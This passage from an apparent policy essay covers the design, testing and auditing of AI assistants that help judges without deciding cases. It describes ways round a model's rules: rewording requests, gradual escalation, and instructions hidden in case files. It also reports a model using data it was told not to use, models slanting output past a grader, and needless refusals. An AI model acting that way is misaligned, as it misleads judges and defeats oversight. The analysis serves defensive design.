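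Since students had either the whole assistant or none of it, the trial can't show whether they benefited from the recommendation or from the assistant finding the right page for them. A third group that saw the quotations but no recommendation would have settled this. If that group had done as well as the students with the whole assistant, the court could drop the recommendations and keep most of the benefit.

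In the trial, if a student ran out of time, the website marked the unanswered requirements as "satisfied", which favours the company. A court's version should instead mark them "not checked" and treat the review as incomplete.

Worledge and colleagues also replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest different races and genders. The assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff rely on the assistant more as they get used to it.

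### Summaries, precedents and access rights

The other design choices have less experimental support, but most of them follow from the ways an assistant's output can mislead a judge.

**Summaries should follow the parties' own headings.** Mrs Dunn's defence has twelve numbered paragraphs, so its summary should have at least twelve lines, including one that reads "The firm sued too late". Ordinary software can count the lines and reject a summary that skips a paragraph. This check would have caught the omission that could have lost her the case. Asking a model to summarise "the key issues" lets it choose which points to include. The method works less well for a rambling defence without headings. A lawyer's headings may also be slanted, but the judge can at least see that the emphasis is the lawyer's.

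Each line should also link to the passage it summarises. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them rely on it less. Links help readers catch invented or distorted statements but not omissions, so a court also needs the paragraph count.

**A search for precedents should cover both sides of the question.** If the judge asks for rulings in which an email restarted the six-year period, the software should also search for rulings in which an email did not. It can show the two lists side by side, with the same amount of detail for each ruling. It should also report how many relevant rulings it found on each side. If courts had decided the question the same way in 40 of 45 cases (an invented figure), showing five rulings from each side without those totals would make the courts look evenly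 divided.

**A draft should have no outcome until the judge enters one.** The software should refuse to write reasons until she has entered the outcome and her own short reasons. If she has given no reason on some point, the software should leave a visible gap in the draft. Otherwise the model may fill the gap with a plausible argument that she never considered.

**The assistant should not rank the parties' credibility.** It may point out that a witness gave one date in a statement and another at the hearing, with links to both. A score of "72% credible" would be a finding of fact. Even a count of contradictions can be unfair, because someone who says more has more chances to contradict herself.

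**Access rights should match the task.** A scheduling tool needs the case number, the expected length of the hearing, everyone's available dates and whether an interpreter is required, but not the claim, the defence or the evidence. The court should enforce this limit through database permissions. Written instructions are weaker, as Everett's trial shows, because the model there had access to the doctors' answers and used them despite its instructions. Staff also have to keep comments such as "weak defence, should be quick" out of the notes field, or the tool will receive a view of the merits anyway.

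### One contested claim from listing to judgment

Suppose the County Court uses such an assistant for Harlow Roofing's claim against Mrs Dunn. Each step limits what the assistant can show and leaves a record of what the judge did.

| Step | What the assistant shows | What it withholds | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Listing | Free dates and rooms | Everything, since it cannot open the case documents | Approval of the hearing length |
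| 2. Reading | A summary in the parties' order, with links | Any view of which points matter most | The questions she has to decide |
| 3. Research | Rulings in both directions | A predicted result | The rulings she has read |
| 4. Hearing | A transcript | Credibility scores and live analysis | Her own notes |
| 5. Decision | Her list of questions and the file | Drafts, recommendations and similar outcomes | Short reasons on each question, then the outcome, or "not ready to decide" |
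| 6. Check | Disputed points that her reasons do not mention | Suggested answers | Her response to each point, and a reason for any change |
| 7. Drafting | A draft based on her reasons, with the model's additions marked | New grounds for the decision | Her edits and her approval of each addition |
| 8. Signing | Formatting and proofreading changes | Automatic changes to the wording | Final approval |

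At step 2, the judge sees a line for paragraph twelve and writes down two questions. Did Harlow Roofing sue in time? If so, does the leak reduce what Mrs Dunn owes? At step 3, she asks whether an email mentioning an unpaid balance acknowledges a debt, and she reads rulings on both sides.

After the hearing, she writes that "I haven't forgotten the balance" shows Mrs Dunn remembered the bill but not that she accepted it. She then enters "claim dismissed". The software locks this decision, so she can add a later one but cannot overwrite the first.

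The assistant drew up its list of disputed points at step 2, before the judge had written anything, so her view could not influence the list. At step 6, separate software compares the list with her reasons. Suppose it finds that she has not mentioned the message Mrs Dunn was answering, in which the firm demanded £8,400. That message may help show what "the balance" meant. The judge opens it, keeps or changes her decision, and writes a sentence explaining why. If she now finds that the claim was in time, she goes back to step 5 to decide about the leak.

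The check can also influence the judge, because it mentions some omissions and not others. It should therefore cover both parties' points in the order they appear in the documents. It is still safer than a recommendation, because she has already formed a view and the check doesn't suggest an answer.

At step 7, the model turns the judge's notes into a judgment. It may add the procedural history and the text of the law she relied on. If it adds an argument she did not make about the email, the software marks the passage and leaves it out unless she accepts it.

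### Whether busy judges will skip the extra steps

Studies give good reason to expect them to try. In *Who Goes First?*, the radiologists who had to diagnose first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, against 36% for the others. They also rated it much lower for speed (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7), though they took no longer. In Everett's trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not fully follow the procedure, even with a researcher there to help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a known trade-off, in which the steps that most reduce over-reliance are often the ones people find most frustrating.

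User satisfaction is a poor reason to remove a step, however. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

Software can make some steps hard to skip. It can keep the drafting button off until the judge has entered her reasons, and it can impose a one-minute wait without her cooperation. But it can't detect whether she spent the minute thinking, and she could type "I prefer the claimant's case" into every box. Forms should at least start blank. The radiologists left about three-quarters of their probability estimates at the preset 0%, and many of those were probably genuine, but there is no way to know which ones.

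Judges are more likely to accept a step that saves them work later. Here, the judge's short reasons serve as the basis of the draft as well as a record. In Shenzhen, AI reportedly cut drafting from an hour to five minutes. If writing the reasons took 12 minutes and the check took three (both invented figures), the total would be 20 minutes, still 40 minutes less than without AI.

Courts should also save the full procedure for cases that need it. An uncontested debt claim can go through a checklist like the one in Los Angeles, and a routine order agreed by both sides needs hardly any of these steps. If every adjournment required written reasons and a waiting period, judges would soon click through the steps without thinking.

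The harder problem is that a judge can paste the file into a private chatbot, which will write a judgment at once. A strict official tool could make this more tempting. The court can reduce the temptation by making its own tool more useful, with links to the file and a reliable search for precedents. It can also block other chatbots on court computers, though it can't stop a judge from using her own phone.

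Some courts don't have even 15 minutes to spare. A justice of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has about five minutes per decision, so she could not follow this procedure in every case, no matter how good the screen design was. Removing the extra steps would speed up the paperwork, but she still wouldn't have time to decide each case herself. Such a court needs fewer cases per judge, or a law that openly lets someone else decide some of them.

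## Writing the assistant's rules and training a model to follow them

Screens and database permissions can stop a judge from opening a draft too early, but they don't control what a model writes when she types a question into a text box. To control those replies, the court has to write rules for how the assistant should respond and then get a model to follow them.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports a New York courts advisory committee's position that a judge may delegate drafting, but not judgment, to AI. The principle is sound, but a model can't apply it as it stands. For example, "Write reasons for dismissing the claim" is a drafting request, but the reasons are also part of the judgment.

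### Four kinds of reply

A usable rule set tells the model which reply each kind of request should get.

| Reply | Requests it covers | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
| Do it | Clerical tasks, and corrections to the form of text the judge wrote | The finished work, with changes marked |
| Do it with sources | Summaries, chronologies, searches for rulings, and drafts of a decision already on record | The work, with a link for each statement and no view on who should win |
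| Return the question | Requests for an outcome, a finding of fact, a reading of the law on these facts or an exercise of discretion | The points she has to settle, what each party says about them, and rulings in both directions |
| Decline | Reasons for a decision that is not on record, credibility scores, predicted results, and requests to keep something out of the log | One sentence saying why, and the nearest thing the assistant can do |

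The assistant should split a mixed request. If the judge types "Summarise the defence and tell me if it works", it should give her the summary and then the open questions. If a single request fits two rows, the lower row applies.

In Harlow Roofing's claim against Mrs Dunn, suppose the judge asks "What should I decide?" The assistant should return the question, with a reply like this one (the paragraph references and counts are invented):

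> The first question is whether Harlow Roofing sued in time. Payment was due on 1 March 2019, and the firm filed its claim on 2 September 2025. Mrs Dunn says this was too late (defence, paragraph 12). The firm says her email of November 2021 restarted the six-year time limit (reply, paragraph 3). Of 11 rulings on similar emails, six found an acknowledgement and five did not. If the claim is in time, the second question is whether the leak reduces the £8,400. Paragraphs 1 to 11 of the defence and the director's statement deal with this.

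This is more useful than a refusal because it gives the judge what she needs to answer the question herself. The software should build the list from every paragraph of the parties' documents so that no question is missing.

"Summarise the defence" calls for a summary with sources. Two of its twelve lines might read:

> Paragraph 4: Mrs Dunn says that water came through the bedroom ceiling in January 2020 (photographs 3 to 5).
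>
> Paragraph 12: Mrs Dunn says that the firm sued too late.

Without the words "Mrs Dunn says", the line about the ceiling would be a finding of fact. "Mrs Dunn merely asserts that the firm sued too late" would be accurate, since she gives the point one sentence, but by writing "merely" the assistant would be telling the judge what to think of the point.

If the judge types "Write reasons for dismissing the claim" and the record contains no decision, the assistant should decline:

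> The case record contains no decision yet, so drafting is off. Once you enter your decision and a short reason on each disputed point, the assistant will turn them into a judgment. Here are the disputed points.

A judge's messages can't show a model whether she has recorded a decision, so ordinary software should look up the decision record and attach its status to every request. Otherwise she could unlock the drafting tool by typing "I've decided to dismiss" before recording her decision.

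### What OpenAI's published rules already cover

A court that buys a model also gets the behaviour trained into it by the company that made it. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In a court's product, the court or its supplier is the developer and the judge is the user, so the court's rules outrank the judge's requests.

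One of its examples resembles a judge asking a court assistant, "What should I decide?" A developer instructs an AI maths tutor not to give students the answer, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the approved reply, the tutor starts on the problem and asks the student for the first step. A court assistant should hold back less than the tutor does, because a judge needs all the relevant material at once rather than one hint at a time.

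The ranking also gives no authority to instructions inside quoted text or uploaded files. Courts need this protection because the parties write most of the case file, and one of them could hide a line in a PDF telling the assistant to leave out the other side's best point.

OpenAI's default rules alone, though, don't keep clerical help separate from adjudication. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions. A model can follow this rule and still recommend dismissing a claim when a judge asks "What should I decide?", because an honest answer pushes no agenda. The *Model Spec* also tells models not to refuse a request unless a rule requires it, so a general-purpose chatbot will probably answer the judge.

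Under the rule on scope, a model must keep to the tasks agreed with the user or developer, and should ask for approval if a wider scope would give much better results. In a court, a judge could then extend the assistant's role by clicking "yes". The court should therefore add an instruction that only the court can widen the scope.

None of this helps when a judge uses a private chatbot that has no instructions from the court. She can tell it never to suggest an outcome, but she can cancel that rule later because her newer message overrides the older one.

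OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026. The main changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, so they do not appear to affect these points.

### The system prompt and rewording

The easiest way to give a model the four rules is to put them in its system prompt. The court can publish the text, change it in minutes and use it with any model. JudgeGPT's prompt never forbade the model to propose an outcome, and adding a sentence that did would have improved it.

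A prompt makes the wanted reply more likely but does not guarantee it. OpenAI writes that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. A model can follow a rule when the judge asks "What should I decide?" but break it when she asks what a careful district judge would do with this file, or types "Complete this sentence: the claim is".

Rewording can change a model's answers a great deal. *Framing Matters* (2026) gave three small open models choices between two options, then reworded the descriptions. Plain paraphrases changed about 18% to 22% of the decisions, while wording that carried a value judgment changed 36% to 47%. The study didn't use court cases or have the models decide whether to answer, but a rule that works for one phrasing may well fail for another.

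The prompt should therefore describe what the assistant's output must not reveal, rather than the wording of requests it must refuse. A judge can get around "Do not answer if the judge asks who should win" by rewording the question. "Do not write anything that shows which result you would choose" still applies when the judge asks what a careful district judge would do, or asks the assistant to finish a sentence that would state the outcome.

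### Fine-tuning on pairs of requests

No one appears to have published a study of training a model to keep clerical help separate from adjudication in a court. The case for each training method therefore rests on how it works in general, and a court that tried one would have to test how well the model keeps to the boundary.

*Fine-tuning* means further training an already trained model on example requests paired with the replies the developer wants. This adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those replies more likely. The prompt then needs fewer instructions, and the behaviour should carry over to requests that resemble the examples.

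What the model learns depends on the training examples. If every request it should send back contains "should" or "decide", the model may react to those words and also send back a clerical question such as "Which form should I use to adjourn?" Including pairs of requests that fall just on either side of the line between clerical help and adjudication makes that shortcut fail.

| The assistant should do this | The assistant should not do this |
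|---|---|
| Find rulings on whether an email acknowledged a debt | Say whether Mrs Dunn's email acknowledged the debt |
| List what each witness said about the date of the leak | Say which witness has the date right |
| Work out interest at the rate in the judge's order | Choose a fair rate of interest |
| List the points in the defence that the judge's draft does not mention | Say whether the draft reaches the right result |
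| Draft a judgment from the judge's reasons, with her decision on record | Draft the same judgment with no decision on record |

In the last pair, the judge's words can be identical and only the record's status differs, so the model has to use that status.

Lawyers should label the training pairs independently and then compare their labels. If they disagree about a request, the court's rule is probably unclear, and the court should fix it before training a model on it. Fine-tuning is also slow to change. If the court moves the boundary between clerical help and adjudication, someone has to write new examples and then retrain and retest the model, whereas changing a prompt takes one edit.

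Fine-tuning the model on the court's thousands of past judgments would train it to do what the rules forbid, because each judgment is an example of adjudication. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025) describes a French report that raises another objection. Models have only the finished ruling, not the hearing or the exchanges that led to it. They may also give too much weight to first-instance rulings, which are numerous but often thin, and too little to the rarer landmark decisions. The report found no acceptable use of AI as a decision aid.

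### Preference training and the cost of a heavy penalty

A fine-tuned model can still add opinions that nobody asked for. The judge requests a summary and gets a good one, followed by "The time-limit defence looks strong." *Preference training* works on this directly. People or an automatic grader score several replies to the same request, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. To discourage unrequested conclusions, the developer can take points off for them:

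score = usefulness − penalty × number of unrequested conclusions

Suppose raters give the plain summary 8 out of 10 for usefulness and the version with an extra sentence of opinion 9, because it saves the reader some thought. Without a penalty, training favours the version with the opinion. With a 3-point penalty for the opinion, that version drops to 6 and training favours the plain summary.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that training a model on human ratings rewards replies the raters find agreeable. Judges who act as raters may like a reply that settles the case for them, so their instructions must tell them to mark such replies down.

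Too large a penalty produces needless refusals. Suppose the grader sometimes mistakes the plain summary "Mrs Dunn says that the firm sued too late" for the assistant's own conclusion. A penalty of 3 lowers the summary's score from 8 to 5, which is still higher than the 2 given to a vague reply such as "The defence raises several issues". But a penalty of 7 lowers it to 1, and training then favours the vague reply.

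OpenAI changed its refusal style in September 2025 to what it calls "safe completion", which should give more helpful and transparent replies near a safety limit. A court assistant should likewise do the part of a request it can and say which part it left out. If it declines without explanation, the judge can't tell whether her request crossed into adjudication or the software made a mistake.

Preference training can also hide an opinion without removing it. If the grader checks only for sentences such as "the defence looks strong", a model can still favour the defence without losing points by giving it more space and putting its best evidence first.

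### A separate classifier and gradual escalation

A *classifier* is a separate program that sorts text into categories. The court can use one to check each request before it reaches the assistant, or each reply before it reaches the judge. This works even with a model the court has bought and can't retrain. As long as the court limits the classifier's output to a label such as "adjudication", the judge cannot change its decision by arguing with it.

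A classifier that reads one request at a time will miss gradual escalation. Suppose the judge types these four requests in order:

1. Find rulings on emails that mention a debt.
2. Which are closest to Mrs Dunn's email?
3. What do the emails that counted as acknowledgements have in common?
4. Does hers have it too?

Request 4 is only five words long and contains no legal question, but the answer to it may decide whether the claim is in time. The classifier therefore needs the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies. The researchers in Pakistan also classified whole conversations, but left out the replies.

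It is hard to say exactly where this conversation crosses the boundary. Request 2 already requires the model to choose which features of an email matter. The assistant could ask the judge to name those features, for example "emails that mention a balance but no sum", and then search for them. By request 4, it should return the question to the judge and place her email next to the ones in the rulings.

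Checking replies is a better defence against rewording, because the classifier can look for an opinion in the reply however the judge phrased the request. But it has to distinguish the assistant's conclusions from the parties', which appear throughout a case file. It also can't detect a missing paragraph unless the court gives it the file too.

### Summaries that lean without recommending anything

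An assistant could follow all four rules and still favour one side through what it leaves out. Cho and colleagues tested this on 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Two language models each summarised every ruling four times, once with no assigned role and once for each of three legal roles, such as judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer. This produced 1,600 summaries.

Other models then listed the facts in each ruling, marked which ones favoured a chosen party, and checked which ones each summary included. The measure of slant is simple:

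lean = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

Summaries for a lawyer on one side generally included fewer facts than summaries for a judge. Surprisingly, summaries written with no role specified also favoured one side. In criminal cases they leaned towards the defence by almost five percentage points, more than the summaries written for defence lawyers did (one to four points).

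These leans are small and varied a lot between settings. In private-law cases, the two grading models gave different results for which side the no-role summaries favoured. The source texts were also finished judgments, in which a court had already decided which facts mattered. A model summarising a raw case file has more to choose from, so the lean there could be larger.

The measure would also miss the problem in Mrs Dunn's case. Suppose the file contains 12 points for her and 12 for the firm, and the summary includes 11 of each. The lean would be zero even if the point missing on her side were the time limit in paragraph twelve. A court has to check that the summary includes each decisive point, as well as count the points on each side.

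Cho and colleagues also warn that models may work out a user's role from earlier messages and adapt to it. If a judge has typed "this defence looks thin", a later summary in the same conversation may be slanted toward her view. Starting every summary in a fresh conversation avoids this.

Summaries can also change a text's tone or overrepresent its beginning. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise news interviews and product reviews. On average, about 22% of summaries changed the overall tone, for example from neutral to negative, and about 6% matched the beginning of the text markedly more closely than the middle. Newer models may do better, and court files are a different kind of text, but a model that favours the beginning may underrepresent a defence that appears in the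 last of twelve paragraphs.

One of their more promising remedies was to split the text into three parts and give each a third of the summary. A rule of one line per paragraph applies the same idea more strictly. Another method made words with negative sentiment less likely, but a court should avoid it because the summary could then describe an alleged fraud as a misunderstanding.

The parties' own wording may also affect the model. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that four families of models judged Chinese news to be more or less misleading and serious depending on how its headlines were framed. A heading such as "The defendant's repeated refusal to pay" could similarly affect a summary of the paragraphs under it. The assistant should show such headings as quotations and base each line of the summary on the paragraph itself.

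### What happens when models judge cases

If a judge gets round the rules, the quality of the model's opinion starts to matter. The largest test of this, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Sixteen models proposed prison sentences based on the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts.

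These details should not affect a sentence. With randomness set to the minimum, changing one of them altered the proposed sentence in 15% to 18% of documents on average (the paper gives both figures). Some of those changes could be noise, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether sentences moved consistently in one direction. They found significant bias in 14 of the 15 models tested at this setting. Models were generally more lenient to women where the defendant's sex affected the sentence, and tended to be harsher on people registered in rural areas where household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns in real courts.

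More accurate models were also more biased, probably because they had learned real courts' habits along with the law. This is another reason not to fine-tune an assistant on past judgments. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones, though most were small or mid-sized and did not reason step by step. They were also poor at sentencing, with an average error of about 65 months.

Models can also respond to pressure from outside the case. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues asked five models to set compensation in 10,000 Chinese labour disputes, with and without statistics about social media comments on labour issues. Adding the statistics raised the awards proposed by the model farui-plus from an average of 1.9 times the real ones to 3.9 times, while those from DeepSeek V2.5 rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 times. This was a severe test, because a model may reasonably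 take anything in its instructions as relevant. Still, the results are a reason to keep material that is not evidence out of the assistant's input.

Other results are more favourable to the models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. So models don't share every human weakness, and human judges are not a perfect standard. Posner and Saran also tried changing the prompt to make the model behave more like the judges, but this didn't work.

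Prompts also did little against order effects, which are changes in judgment caused only by the order of the evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, as people had done with the same cases. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 but still clear.

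Bessis and colleagues then tried three different system prompts. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, one told it to reason carefully, and one also told it to be ready to justify its rating from the case. None removed the effect in either model. Telling the model to reason carefully reduced the effect by about a third of a point in GPT-4o but made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by about 0.4 points.

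The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment does not show how they would answer after writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has also since released newer models. Even so, a court should not expect to remove a model's bias by adding "be impartial" to the prompt.

The assistant also cannot correct for order effects by moving one party's documents, because the same file order could help a party in one task and hurt her in another. The guilt ratings gave extra weight to whatever came last, while some of Alessa's summaries favoured whatever came first.

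None of these experiments shows that a model's bias in sentencing carries over to its summaries. The bias might carry over if the model treats the same details as important in both tasks. A court can test for this by changing one detail in a file and comparing the summaries.

### A test before release

Before judges use the assistant, the court should test whether it returns or declines adjudicative requests and carries out clerical ones. Suppose the court writes 200 requests of each kind. A *crossing* is a reply that answers an adjudicative request. All the test figures here are invented.

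| | Adjudicative requests | Clerical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the test | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong replies | 16 answered | 12 refused |
| Error rate | 8% | 6% |
| Expected number in 1,000 real requests | 200 | 800 |
| Expected errors in 1,000 real requests | 16 crossings | 48 needless refusals |

The test has equal numbers of clerical and adjudicative requests, but the last two rows assume that one real request in five is adjudicative, which is close to the share of delegation in Pakistan. Because that assumption makes clerical requests four times as common, needless refusals outnumber crossings three to one, even though the assistant has a lower error rate on clerical requests.

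The assistant would correctly stop 184 requests and wrongly refuse 48, so about one refusal in five would be a mistake, which judges would notice. If only one request in 20 were adjudicative, it would correctly stop 46 and wrongly refuse 57. Most refusals would then be mistakes, and judges would have good reason to stop taking them seriously.

The error rates are also uncertain. With 16 errors in 200, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%, which would mean 10 to 25 crossings per 1,000 requests. Even an assistant with no crossings in the test could have a true rate of about 1.5%, which would mean three crossings per 1,000 requests.

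A judge whose request is refused may rephrase it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 22% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a model that refuses one phrasing may refuse similar ones, or higher, if the judge learns which phrasings work. The test should therefore include several wordings of each request and some conversations that escalate gradually, none of them taken from the training examples.

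Grading should also follow a strict rule that ignores tone and considers only whether the model did the task. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how models respond to requests that would shift power, gives its grader this instruction. Under the same rule, a court assistant that writes "This is entirely a matter for you, but most courts would dismiss the claim" has crossed into adjudication, despite the polite opening. A friendly paragraph that gives no help with a clerical task counts as a refusal. *PowerBench* uses a language model as the grader and checked its grades against people's on 60 items. A court could do the same, with lawyers labelling the sample.

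The court then has to choose between the two kinds of error. Suppose a stricter version of the assistant answers only four of the 200 adjudicative requests but refuses 40 of the 200 clerical ones. In 1,000 real requests, it would produce four crossings and 160 needless refusals, which is 12 fewer crossings and 112 more refusals than the original version. A crossing can change who wins a case, while a refusal usually wastes a few minutes. That difference may favor the stricter version, but the total number of crossings could still rise if the refusals drive judges to private chatbots.

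Adding a classifier involves the same choice. If it caught three-quarters of the original 16 crossings, four would remain. If it also blocked 2% of the 752 clerical requests that the assistant would have handled, there would be 15 more needless refusals, or 63 in all. The classifier may catch fewer crossings than this, since wording that gets past the assistant may also get past the classifier.

Summaries need a separate test, because an assistant can pass the test above and still leave out a decisive point. The court could take 50 closed files in which lawyers have marked the decisive points, including some that appear only once, late in the file. The assistant summarises each file, and the lawyers count how many of those points the summaries include. They can then have the assistant summarise the same files again with the parties' documents in the opposite order, or with a different name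 or sex for one party, and look for points that appear in only one version.

*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers a free toolkit that automates much of the method in *LLMs on Trial*. Tests on three models found 27 to 30 biased details in each, where chance alone would produce fewer than ten. But the toolkit requires a model to propose sentences, which an assistant that follows its rules should refuse to do. A court can run the toolkit on the underlying model when choosing a supplier, then adapt the method of changing one detail to test the assistant's summaries.

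A test should also cover cases where one party argues badly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has one model write arguments for both parties and another name the winner. A court could use a skilled argument for one side and a single plain sentence for the other, as in Mrs Dunn's defence, and check whether the summary still includes that sentence.

Finally, a passing result applies only to the version the court tested. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company unintentionally lowered a setting in ChatGPT in January 2026, which reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent reasoning, and restored it in February. A court's contract should require the supplier to keep the same model version, and the court should repeat the tests before it accepts a new model, prompt or search tool.

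## Auditing the boundary while the system is in use

Testing before release covers only the requests the testers thought of. In daily use, judges phrase requests in new ways, caseloads grow, and a clerk who used to rewrite drafts may start passing them on unchanged. An auditor can detect these changes only from records of what people did, which the court can't recreate later if it didn't keep them at the time.

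### What to record

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The request, the earlier messages in the conversation, and who typed them | Whether someone asked for an outcome, and whether it was the judge or a clerk |
| The sources the software retrieved, in the order it showed them | Whether the judge saw rulings on both sides |
| The output as it appeared, when it opened on the screen, and the versions of the model, system prompt and search tool | Whether the assistant crossed the boundary, and which version did so |
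| The judge's decision and the time she entered it | Whether she decided before she saw a draft |
| The final text | How much of the draft survived |

It is easy to forget to record when the judge made the decision. Suppose the judge in Mrs Dunn's case enters "claim dismissed" with her reasons at 11:40, then opens the model's draft at 11:52. If the log held only the draft and the signed judgment, which both dismiss the claim, an auditor could not tell whether the judge or the model had chosen that result.

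All five records need the same case number and timestamps from the same clock. If the drafting tool's clock ran 15 minutes slow, it would record the 11:52 draft as 11:37, and the judge would seem to have read it before deciding.

Nobody should be able to rewrite a log entry unnoticed. A common method is to store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Someone outside the court should keep a copy of the latest code, or an insider could change an entry and recalculate all the codes that follow.

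### What Brazil requires

The National Council of Justice's Resolution 615 turns part of this into law. Under Article 19, a judge may choose whether a ruling mentions that generative AI helped to draft it, but the court's internal system must register the use automatically. Article 21 requires activity logs to tag anything that AI generates automatically in a clearly identifiable way. Article 11 requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk tools, but only periodic monitoring and review of low-risk ones. Under Article 42, courts must report adverse events to the national AI committee within 72 hours of identifying them, and describe causes and corrective measures.

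These duties would show that AI was involved in a ruling but little about what it did. The tag on Mrs Dunn's judgment could look the same whether the software had corrected punctuation or decided who won. Article 13 calls for more detail, including the degree of human supervision behind each result, but only for high-risk tools. The risk annex generally classes drafting and summarising as low-risk, so some of the tools most likely to influence a ruling need neither the fuller records nor the regular audits.

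The 72-hour rule also has a gap, because the 72 hours start only when somebody identifies the event, and nobody may ever notice that a summary dropped a time-limit defence. Even if someone did, staff might not count it as an adverse event if the summary tool was running smoothly, because the resolution defines an adverse event as an incident that harms system operations, data security or service delivery. A court could remove that doubt by stating in its own rules that any output that breaches the boundary counts as an incident.

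### How far Brazilian courts comply

In the CNJ's November 2025 survey of 51 courts, 18 said the question about registering generative AI use in rulings did not apply to them. Of the other 33, 16 registered it automatically, four were developing a system and 13 kept no specific record. About half of the courts clearly covered by the duty to register this use were therefore meeting it. Of all 51 courts, 21 said they had complete, auditable logs of their AI tools and nine had none. However, the resolution gave courts until March 2026 to adapt existing projects.

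Few tools face a compulsory audit. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) covers 157 projects reported by courts. Courts had rated 108 as low-risk and only six as high-risk, and had not yet assessed 40. One project was "medium-risk", a class that the resolution does not contain. Regular audits are required only for high-risk tools, so they were not required for at least 50 of the 56 projects that generate text such as orders and judgments. Courts listed an algorithmic impact assessment among the documents for only two of the 157 projects, although the resolution requires one for every high-risk tool. Thirteen projects had public performance reports.

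The national committee is supposed to write an audit protocol and publish an annual report that includes audit results, but it does not appear to have published a general audit protocol or an annual report. The minutes in CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025) record that the committee commissioned a plan for continuous monitoring in November 2025 and noted that courts made little use of Sinapses, the national register. CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025) describes a planned "Sinapses 2.0", which courts would keep up to date instead of answering yearly surveys. The committee's internal rules, CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166* (2026), repeat its duty to define a protocol. In June 2026, CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) still described a protocol for security audits as work to be done.

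Judges rarely disclose AI use publicly, so a court's internal log may be the only record of what the software contributed. Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically say when they use AI, according to CNJ data in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). A manual from Rio de Janeiro's judicial school confirms that telling the parties is optional but keeping the internal record is compulsory (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*).

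### Four measures from the logs

**Share of substantive delegation.** The researchers in Pakistan used a language model to label logged conversations, and a court can do the same. It first needs to know how often the labels are wrong. Suppose lawyers label a sample by hand and find that the classifier recognises 80% of delegating conversations but also flags 8% of the others. If it flags 18% of all conversations, the court can estimate the true share:

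true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (18 − 8) ÷ (80 − 8) ≈ 14%

The share of delegating requests can fall even when judges are delegating as much as before, or more. Judges may have moved their awkward questions to a private chatbot, or the number of delegating requests may have risen as total use grew, as it probably did in Pakistan. The court should therefore also report delegating conversations per 100 decided cases and watch for judges whose use of the official tool suddenly drops.

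Auditors should also check the assistant's replies. The CNJ suggests that tools meant only for summarising or research should block or flag phrases such as "julgo procedente" (roughly, "I find for the claimant"). An auditor can search old logs for the same phrases in minutes. The search would find explicit rulings but miss indirect assessments such as "the time-limit defence looks strong".

If judges accept 95% of the assistant's drafts nearly unchanged, the drafts may be excellent, or nobody may be reading them. The court would hope for a high adoption rate when the assistant writes up a decision and reasons that the judge has already entered. When the draft comes first, the same rate could mean that the model is determining most of the outcomes. An auditor should calculate the adoption rate separately for each order of work and compare both rates with how many planted errors the same judges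 catch.

A low adoption rate isn't proof of independence either. Judges may be throwing away bad drafts after taking the outcome from them.

A simple measure of editing counts the words the judge added, deleted or replaced and divides the total by the length of the draft. In a 2,000-word draft, changing "allowed" to "dismissed" reverses the outcome but counts as an edit of only 0.05%, while cutting 600 words of procedural history counts as 30% and may change nothing that matters. Brazil's MARIA tool would score high on this measure because its drafts are deliberately long.

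Judges who know that the court is counting the words they change can swap a few synonyms to make their review look more thorough. It is better to measure changes to the outcome, the findings of fact and the legal reasons separately, and to have a lawyer read a sample of them.

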